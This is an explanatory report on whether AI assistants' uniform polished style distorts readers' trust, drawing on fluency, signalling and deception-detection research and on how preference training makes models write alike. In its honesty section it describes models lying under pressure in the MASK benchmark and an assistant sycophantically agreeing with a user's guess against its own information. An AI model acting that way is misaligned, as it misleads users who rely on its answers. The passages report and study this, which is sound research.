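# Does a polished house style make people distrust honest AI answers?

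## What a house style is and what it could do to trust

Much of the prose that AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini write sounds alike: fluent, orderly, agreeable and often a little corporate. This style may lead some readers to doubt an honest answer because it sounds like public relations, and others to believe a wrong answer because they take polish for competence.

A plain question of fact shows what there is to vary. By June 2026 astronomers had confirmed the orbits of 293 moons of Saturn. An assistant could give that number in any of these ways:

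> Saturn has 293 confirmed moons, more than every other planet put together. The largest, Titan, is bigger than Mercury.

> I think it's 293, but astronomers keep finding small ones, so the count has probably gone up since.

> Thank you for your question! Based on currently available information, Saturn has 293 confirmed moons. Please note that figures are subject to change, and we recommend consulting official sources.

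All three contain the same number. The first is the most fluent, meaning it reads the most easily, though a fluent text can be false. The second contains hedges, words or phrases that weaken the speaker's commitment to a claim, here "I think" and "probably". The third is in corporate register, the guarded, impersonal and upbeat wording of company statements, including their stock disclaimers. A house style is the wording, structure and tone that recur in an assistant's answers whatever the subject and however certain the matter, so it can only be seen across many answers, not in any one of these three. The disclaimer about changing figures looks like a hedge, but if the assistant attaches it to every answer, readers can't use it to judge how uncertain this particular number is.

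Developers can change an answer's style while leaving its content mostly unchanged. *PersonaFactory* (2026), a method for adding stylistic variety to training conversations, defines twelve answer styles along eight axes, including register, structure, warmth and certainty, and requires every style to keep each fact, step and number the answer needs. But a hedge is partly content, because changing "it's 293" to "I think it's 293" changes what the speaker has committed to, while adding a friendly greeting does not. Experiments that vary hedging therefore change some of the content along with the style.

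The sameness has much to do with how developers train assistants. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, which lets it imitate almost any kind of writing. Preference training then adjusts it towards the answers people prefer. The model writes two or more answers to the same request, and people mark the one they like best. The developer uses many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how people would rate a new answer. The reward model scores new answers from the assistant, and an algorithm changes the assistant's parameters to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Some methods skip the reward model and work from the choices directly, and in others a language model replaces the human judges. Judges can respond to tone as well as to facts. In *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (2026),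 the preferences an AI judge had to apply included one for answers that were "friendly and relaxed, not robotic" and another for professional answers without small talk or lecturing. A single score combines how correct an answer is with how well it reads, so a manner that raters like on average can spread to every answer.

### True, honest, sincere-seeming, relied upon

*Representation Engineering* (2023), a paper on reading and steering the internal states of language models, distinguishes a truthful model, which avoids false statements, from an honest one, which asserts what it thinks is true. Honesty therefore depends on whether an answer matches the model's own information, even if that information is wrong.

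Saturn supplies an easy case. On 11 March 2025 the International Astronomical Union recognised 128 new moons at once and took the count from 146 to 274, as Space.com reported in *Saturn officially has 128 more moons* (2025). An assistant whose training data ended before that date, and which answers "146", is honest and wrong. Other combinations are just as easy to construct:

| What the assistant does | True? | Honest? | Likely to seem sincere? |
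|---|---|---|---|
| States plainly that Saturn has 146 moons, on information from 2024 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gives 293, its best information, wrapped in thanks and disclaimers | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| Has information pointing to 274, but warmly agrees with a user who guesses 293 | Yes | No | Yes |

An accuracy test gives full marks to an assistant that agrees with a lucky guess. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures honesty separately from accuracy. It asks a model about a fact three times in neutral terms and takes its consistent reply as its belief. It then gives the model a reason to state something else, and counts a statement that contradicts the belief as a lie. None of the leading models tested was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of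 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60). These rates are for models from early 2025, but the opposite signs of the correlations matter more here, because they mean that a developer cannot infer a model's honesty from its accuracy score.

Honesty also covers confidence. An honest answer says what the model's information supports, with matching confidence, though it can still be wrong. The MASK test doesn't catch overconfidence, since a model that firmly states a weakly supported belief has not contradicted it. Broader definitions count overconfidence as a failure of honesty. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) reduces the competing definitions to self-knowledge, which means recognising the limits of what the model knows, and self-expression, which means expressing that knowledge faithfully. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models lists calibration as part of honesty,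 as thezvi sets out in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*. An assistant is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often its claims are correct, so about 80% of the claims it calls 80% likely should turn out right.

Perceived sincerity is the degree to which a reader believes the speaker means what they say. Readers judge it from the text, without seeing the model's information, so it can change even when the answer's truth and honesty do not. The thanks and disclaimers in the corporate answer may lower perceived sincerity even though the figures stay the same.

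Reliance is whether the reader acts on the answer, for example by writing 293 on the worksheet without looking it up first. Trust, by contrast, is an attitude. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines it as, roughly, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Someone can distrust an assistant and still rely on its answer because no other source is available.

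### The penalty, the bonus and the discrimination gap

A trust penalty occurs when style alone makes readers trust an honest or correct answer less. A misplaced trust bonus occurs when style alone makes readers trust an answer more, and the answer's quality does not justify the increase. To show either, a researcher has to change the style while keeping the content fixed, then compare the results. It would be a penalty if readers rated the correct 293 lower in corporate register than in plain words, and a misplaced bonus if they rated the outdated 146 higher once it read smoothly. The same house style could produce both effects, in different readers or on different subjects.

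A disclosure effect, a change in trust that comes from learning or suspecting that AI wrote a text when the text itself is unchanged, is easy to mistake for either. An experimenter can try to isolate it by changing only the label on a text, but readers may still recognize AI writing by its style. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed reasoning questions with either a language model or another person, and were told only that they were talking to "an advisor". Of those who talked with the model, 94% correctly judged it to be an AI. Its messages had a median length of 237 characters, against 56 for the human advisers, and came almost five times as fast per character. A trust rating does not show whether a reader who doubts such a message dislikes the wording or what the wording reveals about its author.

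Average trust is a poor guide to whether a style helps people, since a reader can trust everything more without trusting the right things more. The discrimination gap compares trust in right and wrong answers:

**G = (average trust in correct answers) − (average trust in wrong answers)**

Suppose a reader rates their trust in each of four answers on a scale from 0 to 100. In a plain style, the two correct answers get 70 and 60 and the two wrong ones get 50 and 40, so the gap between the averages is G = 65 − 45 = 20. If a polished rewrite adds 20 points to every answer, the averages become 85 and 65 and G is still 20, so the reader trusts the answers more but is no better at telling right from wrong. Any constant *c* added to every rating cancels in the same way: (65 + *c*) − (45 + *c*) = 20.

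The level of trust still matters for what the reader does. Say this reader acts on any answer that scores 60 or more:

| Style | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Gap | Reader acts on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 70, 60 | 50, 40 | 20 | both correct answers |
| Polished (+20) | 90, 80 | 70, 60 | 20 | all four |
| Off-putting (−20) | 50, 40 | 30, 20 | 20 | none |

With the gap fixed at 20, the polished style leads the reader to accept two wrong answers, while the off-putting style leads the reader to reject two good ones. A study therefore needs to report both the average and the gap.

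The formula applies to behaviour as well as ratings. On the last question in the experiment with human and AI advisers, Jones and colleagues had the adviser argue for a true claim about half the time and a false one otherwise. The language model persuaded people in 78% of cases when its claim was true and 63% when it was false, a gap of 15 points. For human advisers, the figures were 65% and 33%, a gap of 32 points. This resembles the polished row of the table, with more agreement with both true and false claims and no better sorting of true from false. But the difference between the two gaps was not statistically significant, and the model differed from the human advisers in knowledge and length as well as style.

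*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) uses "discrimination gap" differently from this report, to mean the difference between how well a model's internal confidence separates right answers from wrong ones and how well its readers can tell them apart. Its experiments also show a misplaced trust bonus, since longer explanations made readers more confident in answers that were no more accurate.

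A style can widen the gap only if it changes with the quality of the answer, as when hedges appear on doubtful answers but not on sound ones. How well this works depends on how well the model can detect doubtful answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) distinguishes estimating the average error rate from identifying which answers are wrong, and finds models much weaker at the second. On realistic factual questions, a model's confidence score ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one roughly 70 to 85% of the time. In the paper's example, cutting a model's error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers would mean discarding more than half of its valid ones.

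### What experiments vary and what they measure

The ideal experiment would vary an assistant's honesty and style separately and observe what readers do. Most of the evidence is less direct, because researchers usually vary the answers' accuracy or who appears to have written them.

Accuracy is easier to vary in an experiment than honesty. Jones and colleagues compared an assistant that always argued for the right answer with one that always argued for the wrong one. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they went along with the accurate assistant 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the two assistants were about equally persuasive. This is strong evidence that people struggle to detect inaccuracy from conversation alone. It is weaker evidence about honesty, because a model told to argue for a falsehood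 is usually both wrong and dishonest.

Their human advisers each answered the questions privately, then had to argue for a randomly assigned side, which contradicted their own answer on 48% of trials. On the last question, these advisers persuaded people 50% of the time when they argued for what they believed and 48% when they argued against it. Insincerity by itself did not measurably reduce their success, but its effect depended on whether the assigned claim was true. Advisers arguing against their own answer succeeded 74% of the time when the claim was true and 26% when it was false, compared with 56% and 43% for advisers arguing for their own answer.

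Repeating this with a language model requires a way to establish what the model believes. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that honesty is "operationally undefined" where researchers lack insight into what a model assesses to be true. As a workaround, a trust experiment could borrow the neutral questioning that Ren and colleagues use.

Trust questionnaires often combine several impressions into one score. The ten-item scale in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) covers whether the system is competent, whether its developers had good intentions, whether the user would act on its information, and whether the user "would characterise the AI system as honest". If a house style made an assistant seem more capable but less sincere, the two changes could cancel out in the average, and the study would show no effect.

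Trust ratings also do not reliably predict behaviour. Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed studies of automation in *The relationship of trust and dependence* and found that the correlation across people between trusting automation and depending on it was "quite low" on average. In *Towards a Trust Reliance Paradox?* (2021), Schmitt, Wambsganss and colleagues found that 156 participants trusted incorrect algorithmic advice less but still shifted their answers towards it. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) described AI as bad at mathematics but kept using it because it was available at two in the morning and did not judge them. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) is the closest of these studies to the question of style because it varied how warm an assistant was and how much it tailored its answers. In every version, between 38% and 44% of participants reversed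 an approval after talking to the assistant. Trust in the assistant's competence was the only kind of trust in the study that predicted the decision, and it did not predict it strongly.

However, trust ratings broadly matched what people did in the experiment with human and AI advisers. *PaperTrail* (2026), a study of tools for answering questions about research papers, also found that with an ordinary interface, people who trusted the model more edited its text less (a correlation of 0.57). The link was not significant when the interface set out the claims and the evidence for them. Trust ratings may reflect reliance fairly well when readers have little to go on except their general impression of the assistant, but less well when they can check its answers.

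Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured behaviour against the correctness of the advice, and concluded that trust ratings do not necessarily show whether people rely on AI appropriately. Two of the measures they describe correspond closely to the trust penalty and the misplaced trust bonus. Relative AI reliance measures how often people who start out wrong switch to correct advice, so a trust penalty with practical consequences should lower it. Relative self-reliance measures how often people who start out right keep their answer after receiving wrong advice, so a misplaced trust bonus should lower it. Both measures require the person's answer from before the advice, which an experimenter can ask for but logs of real conversations seldom contain. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that such logs record what users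 say next but reveal little about their private beliefs and later decisions.

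## Why readers might take style as a sign of honesty

Readers can't see what an assistant knows, so they judge its answers partly by their style. That makes sense only if polish correlates with something worth trusting, such as knowledge, effort or good faith. Psychologists, economists and researchers who study lying have each examined such a link, and their findings predict that polish will raise trust in some cases and lower it in others.

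### Easy text feels truer

People are more inclined to believe a statement that is easy to read. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, showed 229 students statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that stood out strongly or moderately against a white screen. The students called more of the statements true when the colour stood out strongly, although colour had no bearing on whether they were true. The effect was small, about 0.13 standard deviations, or roughly a quarter of the typical effect of having encountered a statement before.

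Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, argue that people are usually right to treat ease of processing as a sign of truth. Repetition makes a statement easier to process, and true statements are probably repeated more often than false ones. The Cheops pyramid, for example, has one true height but many possible false ones, so no single false figure is likely to circulate as widely as the true one. In their example, 90% of the statements a person has encountered before are true and the person accepts 60% of them, so the person is right (0.9 × 0.6) + (0.1 × 0.4) = 58% of the time.

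That beats guessing, but someone who accepted every statement would be right 90% of the time. The calculation assumes that false statements become as fluent as true ones once people have heard them, so fluency can't help anyone tell them apart. The person beats chance only because most of the statements are true. An assistant's fluency doesn't depend on people having heard the claim before, since the model can phrase anything smoothly, and "Saturn has 146 moons" reads as easily as "Saturn has 293 moons".

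Readers think less of an author whose writing is needlessly difficult. Oppenheimer (2006), in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, took six personal statements for graduate school and replaced their nouns, verbs and adjectives with the longest synonyms in a thesaurus. On a scale from −7 (confident rejection) to 7 (confident acceptance), Stanford students gave the originals an average of 0.67 and the altered versions −2.1. In another experiment, he replaced the long words in a sociology abstract with shorter ones, and ratings of the author's intelligence rose from 4.26 to 4.80 out of 7.

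The experiments were small, with 27 to 85 students each. The test statistic he reports for the thesaurus effect (F = 2.46) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.09, above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. But his first four experiments all had results in the same direction, including one that changed only the font.

These findings predict that readers will rate an AI assistant's answer higher if it is smooth and plain, and lower if it is padded and corporate. But Oppenheimer's readers judged intelligence and suitability for admission, not trustworthiness, and he suggests that any effect on trustworthiness would depend on what readers associate with fluency.

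Readers can also correct for fluency when they see where it comes from. In Oppenheimer's last experiment, 27 students read an essay either in normal print or in faint, streaky print from a printer low on toner. Those who read the badly printed version rated its author as more intelligent (5.0 against 4.0), apparently because they blamed the printer for the difficulty and then overcorrected. A reader who knows that software makes every answer smooth might stop counting smoothness in an answer's favor, or overcorrect and rate a good answer too low. Fluency itself could reduce trust in this way, but one experiment this small is weak evidence for it.

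### What polish used to cost

Economists explain trust in polish by what it costs. In signalling theory, which Michael Spence set out in 1973, a sign is informative only if it is harder to produce without the quality it stands for. Suppose that being taken for an expert is worth 10 to a writer, and that a polished report costs an expert 4 in time and effort but costs a novice 15. Experts will polish and novices won't bother, so readers can treat polish as a mark of expertise. The sign works as long as

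**cost to an expert < benefit of being believed < cost to a novice**

If an AI tool cuts both costs to 1, novices polish too and the sign stops working.

*Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025), a study of the impressions people form from written messages, gives the example of a handwritten apology, which is more credible than a text message because it takes more effort and is harder to fake. But if an insincere person could write the note as easily as a sincere one, and gained as much from it, the recipient couldn't take the effort as a sign of sincerity.

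An assistant can polish a wrong answer as easily as a right one. Readers who understand this should ignore the polish, but others will keep trusting polished answers more. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) calls this mistake the "Fluency Trap", and its experiment detected no difference between readers' ratings of fluent fabrications and of true text. Corporate wording was easy to produce long before AI. Any company can thank its customers and add a disclaimer, whether or not its product is good, so readers have had years to learn to discount that style.

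On Freelancer.com, a large online job market, writing a cover letter for a particular job used to take effort, so the letter gave employers a clue to the worker's ability. Such letters now take little effort to write. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, built a model of this market and simulated what would happen if employers could learn nothing about ability from written applications. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth by ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often.

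In April 2023 the site gave some of its workers a tool that wrote a tailored letter at one click, and employers could not see who had used it. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) found in *Signaling in the Age of AI* that the correlation between tailored letters and callbacks then fell by 52%. The drop appeared in the first month and was larger among experienced employers. The correlation between callbacks and workers' reputation scores rose by 22%. OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month before the tool, so the tool may not account for the whole change. Either way, employers seem to have given tailored letters less weight soon after they became easy to produce.

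### Why an honest manner is a poor guide

Many people believe they can see or hear when someone is lying. *Deception detection research*, a philosophical paper on trusting what others tell us, describes the folk theory behind this belief, which is that lying makes people nervous and observers catch liars by noticing the signs.

Experiments give the theory little support. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006), a meta-analysis by Bond and DePaulo, found that people correctly classified 54% of statements as truths or lies, where guessing would give 50%. They judged 61% of truths to be honest, but also 53% of lies.

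People differ greatly in how honest they seem but very little in how well they detect lies. *It's the deceiver, not the receiver* (Law, Jackson and colleagues, 2018) summarises a further meta-analysis by Bond and DePaulo, which covered 247 samples. The speakers' credibility had a reliability of 0.75, where 1 means perfectly consistent scores, while the judges' accuracy had a reliability of only 0.13. Law and colleagues also ran two experiments in which judges heard or watched German speakers, and again found no sign of consistent differences in the ability to spot lies.

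Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, calls the overall impression a speaker gives "demeanour". In *Deception and Deception Detection*, a summary of his research, he concludes that for most people an honest demeanour is unrelated to actual honesty. Some people lie smoothly, and some honest people are so awkward that others doubt them. Levine (2021) calls both groups "mismatched" in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*.

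*Is It the Judge, the Sender, or Just the Individual Message?*, an analysis of more than 45,000 judgments, qualifies this. It found that some messages were easier to judge than others, but no speakers were easier to judge overall. Demeanour can explain this because observers will be right about the truths and wrong about the lies of someone who always seems honest, so their accuracy for that person averages out.

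An assistant with a fixed house style resembles a person whose manner never changes. Readers will tend to believe its answers if the style seems sincere and doubt them if it sounds like a press office, whether or not the answers are honest. The comparison is loose, because much of this research used recordings of people speaking and a false answer from an assistant is often an honest mistake.

According to Levine's truth-default theory, people usually accept what others tell them until something prompts suspicion. This works well where most people are honest. At Bond and DePaulo's rates, with 61% of truths and 47% of lies judged correctly, a judge who hears nine truths for every lie is right about 60% of the time. Suspicion makes people less accurate about truths and more accurate about lies, and Levine reports that these effects cancel out when truths and lies are equally common. Suspicion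 then lowers trust without making people better at telling truths from lies.

Corporate wording might trigger this kind of suspicion in readers of an assistant's answer, though Levine developed his theory for communication between people. The theory also raises a problem for experiments, because asking people to rate an answer's honesty may itself make them suspicious and so affect their ratings.

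### Do the usual checks work on a chatbot?

Levine (2022), in *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, advises interviewers to ignore demeanour and to check what a person says against the context and other evidence. The philosopher P.D. Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, doubts that readers can do much of this with a chatbot. He considers five ways in which people decide whether to believe a claim they find online:

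- whether the source is an established authority
- whether it writes like someone who knows the subject
- whether the claim is plausible
- whether the source is right about things the reader already knows
- whether other sources agree

His argument about style is the most relevant to polish. Someone who learns to write like a physicist usually picks up some physics along the way, so a person's expert style is some evidence of knowledge. A language model learns the style from text and can produce it whether or not the physics is right. The argument applies even to knowledgeable models, as long as their right and wrong answers sound the same.

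Magnus's case against authority is weaker. He argues that a chatbot models discourse but not the world, so it cannot care about truth and everything it writes is "bullshit" in Harry Frankfurt's sense, speech produced without regard for truth. He considers one counterexample, a language model that was trained only on records of Othello games and formed an internal representation of the board. He replies that a chatbot's training mixes such records with everything else people write, including essays on Shakespeare's play, and that this other material can mislead it.

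That is a good reason to expect mistakes, but it doesn't show that the model has no information about the world. Magnus also denies that chatbots can be sincere or insincere, because they have no beliefs for their statements to match. But Ren and colleagues found that models under pressure often contradict the answers they consistently give to neutral questions. So a model's statements can depart from its usual answers, whether or not those answers count as beliefs.

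He accepts that readers can reject absurd answers. When he asked ChatGPT about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, it said the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, which is obviously wrong. But he thinks readers have no reason to trust a plausible answer, because a chatbot's signs of confidence or timidity are "set independently of the claims made". Taken literally, that is too strong, since *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* reports that models' confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones to some extent, though the wording a reader sees may not convey this.

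Testing a chatbot on a topic the reader knows can also mislead. ChatGPT did well on inductive risk, a much-discussed topic in the philosophy of science, but badly on the obscure thesis related to it. Magnus tested the 2023 version, and assistants can now search the web and link to the pages they find, so a reader can check them. He would ask why that reader needs the chatbot at all, and one answer is that checking a page is quicker than finding it.

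Asking several chatbots helps less than asking several people, because models from different companies produce similar outputs and may share their errors (*LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, 2026). Magnus concedes that readers could combine methods or find new ones, and that his survey doesn't prove chatbots can't be trusted.

Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, considers checking the content more reliable. He argues that readers automatically compare each claim with what they already know, but may ignore a mismatch when the prose is fluent and confident. The comparison only helps readers who know something relevant, so someone with no idea how many moons Saturn has would have no reason to doubt an answer of 146.

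### A worked example

How much should polish change a reader's mind? The numbers here are purely illustrative. Suppose that 70% of the answers a reader meets are reliable, and the next one is polished. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that it is reliable:

**P(reliable | polished) = P(polished | reliable) × P(reliable) ÷ P(polished)**

P(polished) is the share of all answers that are polished, whether reliable or not. It is easiest to count them out of 100, of which 70 are reliable and 30 are not:

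| Where the polished answer comes from | Polished and reliable | Polished and unreliable | Chance that a polished answer is reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human writers, who polish 60% of reliable answers and 30% of unreliable ones | 42 | 9 | 42 ÷ 51 = 82% |
| An assistant that polishes everything | 70 | 30 | 70 ÷ 100 = 70% |
| Marketing copy, with polish on 30% of reliable texts and 60% of unreliable ones | 21 | 18 | 21 ÷ 39 = 54% |

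Only the ratio between the two rates of polish matters. Rates of 20% and 10% would also give 82%, because polish would still be twice as common in reliable answers as in unreliable ones.

When an assistant polishes everything, readers can't tell from its style which answers are reliable, so their belief in each one should stay at 70%. Readers who learned to trust polish from good human writers will trust every answer 12 points too much (a misplaced trust bonus), while those who learned to distrust it from marketing copy will trust every answer 16 points too little (a trust penalty). Both habits may have worked well on the texts where readers learned them.

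All this assumes that the style is uniform, which researchers have to measure. If an assistant's prose grew clumsier whenever it lacked information, polish would again be a sign of reliability. Polishing can also remove information from the original text. *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals* cites research in which language models made uncertain statements sound more certain when they reworked clinical text.

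Readers may still recognise from a uniform style that an AI wrote the answer. If they do, they should adjust the starting figure of 70% to reflect how often this assistant is right on this kind of question. If it is right 90% of the time, they should trust the answer more.

### What would make the habits fade

People can learn to treat fluency as a sign that a statement is false. Reber and Unkelbach describe a 2007 experiment by Unkelbach in which some participants first saw statements they already knew to be true or false, with all the false ones in the colour that was easier to read. When these participants then judged unfamiliar statements, they believed the hard-to-read ones more. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016) found this reversal harder to teach when the fluency came from repetition than from colour.

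The extra trust that readers give polished answers should therefore shrink if they repeatedly find mistakes in them. In ordinary use, they may seldom notice such mistakes. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, people followed the accurate assistant more than the inaccurate one only when they learned the correct answers afterwards.

But readers who know that an assistant polishes everything and is sometimes wrong can work out, without checking every answer, that polish won't help them find the errors. Similar reasoning may explain how employers on Freelancer.com adjusted within a month, before they could have seen much of the new hires' work. Familiarity may also help, because fluency affects belief most when it is unexpected, and regular users come to expect it from an assistant.

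The penalty could last longer. Someone who dismisses a corporate-sounding answer has little reason to find out later whether it was right, and real marketing copy keeps reinforcing the habit. The habit should fade in people who have to use the assistant anyway, for example at work, and who find that its answers turn out to be right. They could learn to trust the assistant and still distrust advertisements. Reber and Unkelbach point out that experienced readers of murder mysteries know the obvious solution is never the right one, and apply that rule only to murder mysteries.

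A reader who can't tell which texts come from an AI has no such boundary to go by. On Freelancer.com, Cui and colleagues found that tailoring became less strongly linked to callbacks even in letters written without the site's tool, so workers who still tailored their own letters got less credit for it.

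## How preference training makes assistants write alike

If an assistant writes every answer in the same style, readers can't use the style to judge which answers to believe. Several research groups have measured how uniform model text is at different stages of training. They agree that models write alike to some degree, but disagree about how much preference training contributes.

### How alike the answers are

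Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected real requests with no single right answer, such as writing a motto or describing a product. They gave each model 100 of these requests, 50 times each, and reported detailed results for 25 models. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, and scored each pair of answers by how closely their embeddings matched, with 1 for a perfect match. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. For the same request, answers from one model averaged more than 0.8 in 79% of cases, and answers from two different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. Asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which were made by different companies, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

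Two answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary, so they will score as more similar than unrelated answers even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that 20 to 32% of same-request pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after accounting for this overlap. Neither group collected human answers for comparison. In Schaeffer and colleagues' test, 80.5% of 750 metaphors about time compared it to a river, but people might often choose a river too.

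Embeddings mostly capture an answer's content rather than its style. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) measures style directly, with a method that the linguist Douglas Biber published in 1988. The method counts 67 grammatical features in each text, such as past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns, then uses a statistical technique called factor analysis to find groups of features that rise and fall together across many texts. Past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns are both common in fiction and rare in contracts, so they belong to the same group, which Biber interpreted as a scale from narrative to non-narrative writing.

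Biber's analysis found six such scales in English. A text's position on a scale is the total of how many standard deviations each of its features is above or below average. If past-tense verbs are 2 standard deviations above average and third-person pronouns are 1 above, they add 3 points towards the narrative end.

Milička and colleagues gave models the first 500 words of texts by human authors and told them to continue in the same style. They then compared each continuation with what the author had written next. Authors also drift a little within a text, so the benchmark divides the model's drift by a measure of that human variation:

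**standardised drift = average gap between human and model continuations ÷ standard error of the gap between the two halves of the human texts**

For example, a model that drifts by 3 points on a scale with a standard error of 0.15 would score 20. Most of the models drifted in the same directions. Their continuations were more informational and less conversational than the originals, and they referred to things more explicitly, relying less on the reader to know the situation. The models had been told to imitate someone else, so the shared drift suggests a pull towards a common style.

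A few models did reproduce the authors' styles closely, depending on the prompt and settings. Milička and colleagues also note a growing consensus that ChatGPT and Gemini each have a recognisable style, as people do. So "alike" here means that models differ from human writing in similar ways, though the assistants can still differ from one another.

These measurements don't show whether an assistant's wording changes when it is likely to be wrong, which is the question that matters most to a reader. Jiang and colleagues used requests with no right answer, and Milička and colleagues told the models that their text need not be factually correct.

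### What each stage of training adds

Before preference training, developers usually put a model through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers. A model that has had neither kind of training is called a base model. If preference training causes the sameness, base models should write in more varied ways, and that variety should shrink after supervised fine-tuning.

Fortier, Chen and West (2026) found in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that much of the similarity in assistants' writing arises before preference training. They gave the 100 requests from *Artificial Hivemind* to four openly published models after each stage of training. The answers were already very similar after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training increased the similarity only modestly.

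They then tested whether fine-tuning gives a model its favourite answers or brings out ones it already has. They fine-tuned a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of which concerned the topics they later asked about. The model still favoured one comparison for four of the five topics. When they added one example comparing time to a sandwich, the model did not use that comparison and wrote that time was a river in 48% of its answers. When they instead added one example of the comparison the model already favoured, the share of answers using it rose to between 48 and 92%, depending on the topic. They conclude that a base model already favours certain answers and that fine-tuning amplifies this preference.

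That conclusion concerns ideas, and a model could choose the river every time while still varying its tone. It is also hard to find a base model that assistants haven't influenced. Milička and colleagues point out that recent base models, including Llama, may have learned from web text that other language models wrote, so they used davinci-002, an older OpenAI model, for a cleaner comparison. Some of the leanings in a 2024 base model could therefore come from the preference training of earlier assistants.

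Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, compared style features and went further, arguing that preference training does not worsen the stylistic distortion at all. The study counted 24 features, including headings, bullet points and phrases such as "delve into", and divided each model's rate by the rate in a large sample of web text. It then averaged the ratios for four base models and their trained versions:

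| Model | Base version | Trained version |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 8.1 times the web rate | 104.6 times |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.0 times | 10.9 times |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4 times | 10.6 times |
| Mistral 7B | 2.9 times | 7.0 times |

The average rose in three of the four pairs. None of the differences was statistically significant, but a sample this small could easily miss a real effect. A single feature can also dominate an average. The trained OLMo model used headings at about 2,100 times the web rate, which accounts for more than four-fifths of its average. Mahapatra identifies preference training based on human feedback only for the two Llama models, whose averages moved in opposite directions.

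The high figures for base models have a simpler explanation, which Mahapatra calls context shift. The test prompts mostly call for explanations, while the web also contains other kinds of writing, such as fiction and conversation. People also use headings when they write explanations, so human-written explanations would be a fairer baseline than the whole web.

Two studies from October 2026 each tracked one construction through training, with different results. Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Not X, but When*, counted the Mandarin equivalent of "not X, but Y" in openly published models. It became more frequent after supervised fine-tuning in all five model families they examined, and more frequent again after preference training in the two families where they could check. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, had models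 write research papers and counted "rather than" in them. In Tülu 3 8B, which Peng and colleagues also used, the phrase was no more common after preference training than before.

Neither study found that open models used these constructions as heavily as commercial assistants typically do. Peng and colleagues found that commercial models used the Mandarin construction 2.4 to 8.7 times per 10,000 characters, while ten of the twelve open versions they tested used it at less than half the lowest of those rates. GPT-4o, a commercial model from 2024 that had undergone preference training, used "rather than" no more often than human authors did in 2019, but GPT-6-sol used it in every paper it wrote. So preference training doesn't automatically produce these habits, and their cause is probably in data that the companies keep private.

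The evidence that preference training makes assistants write alike is stronger for single words than for whole constructions. In *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts*, Juzek, Ming and Hernandez (2026) describe research that has linked chat assistants' overuse of certain words to this stage, though most of it covers scientific English. They propose a score for how much of a shift in vocabulary comes from preference learning, so that researchers would not have to choose suspicious words by hand. Peng and colleagues describe the experiment that would settle whether preference training also causes the overuse of a whole construction. Researchers would train several copies of the same fine-tuned model, changing only the preference pairs that contain the construction, and compare the results.

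### How a slight preference becomes a habit

The raters whose choices drive preference training judge answers partly by their appearance. Zamaraeva and colleagues summarise earlier research in which raters and reward models favoured longer answers, lists, bold text, links and emojis, as well as answers that matched the user's views. In one of those studies, much of the measured improvement from preference training came from length alone.

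The reward model learns these tastes along with everything else. In the usual method, it gives each answer a score *r*, and its training adjusts the scores to fit this formula:

**P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))**

Suppose raters see pairs of equally good answers, one with bullet points and one without, and choose the one with bullet points 55% of the time. The formula fits that result if bullet points add ln(0.55 ÷ 0.45) = 0.20 to an answer's score.

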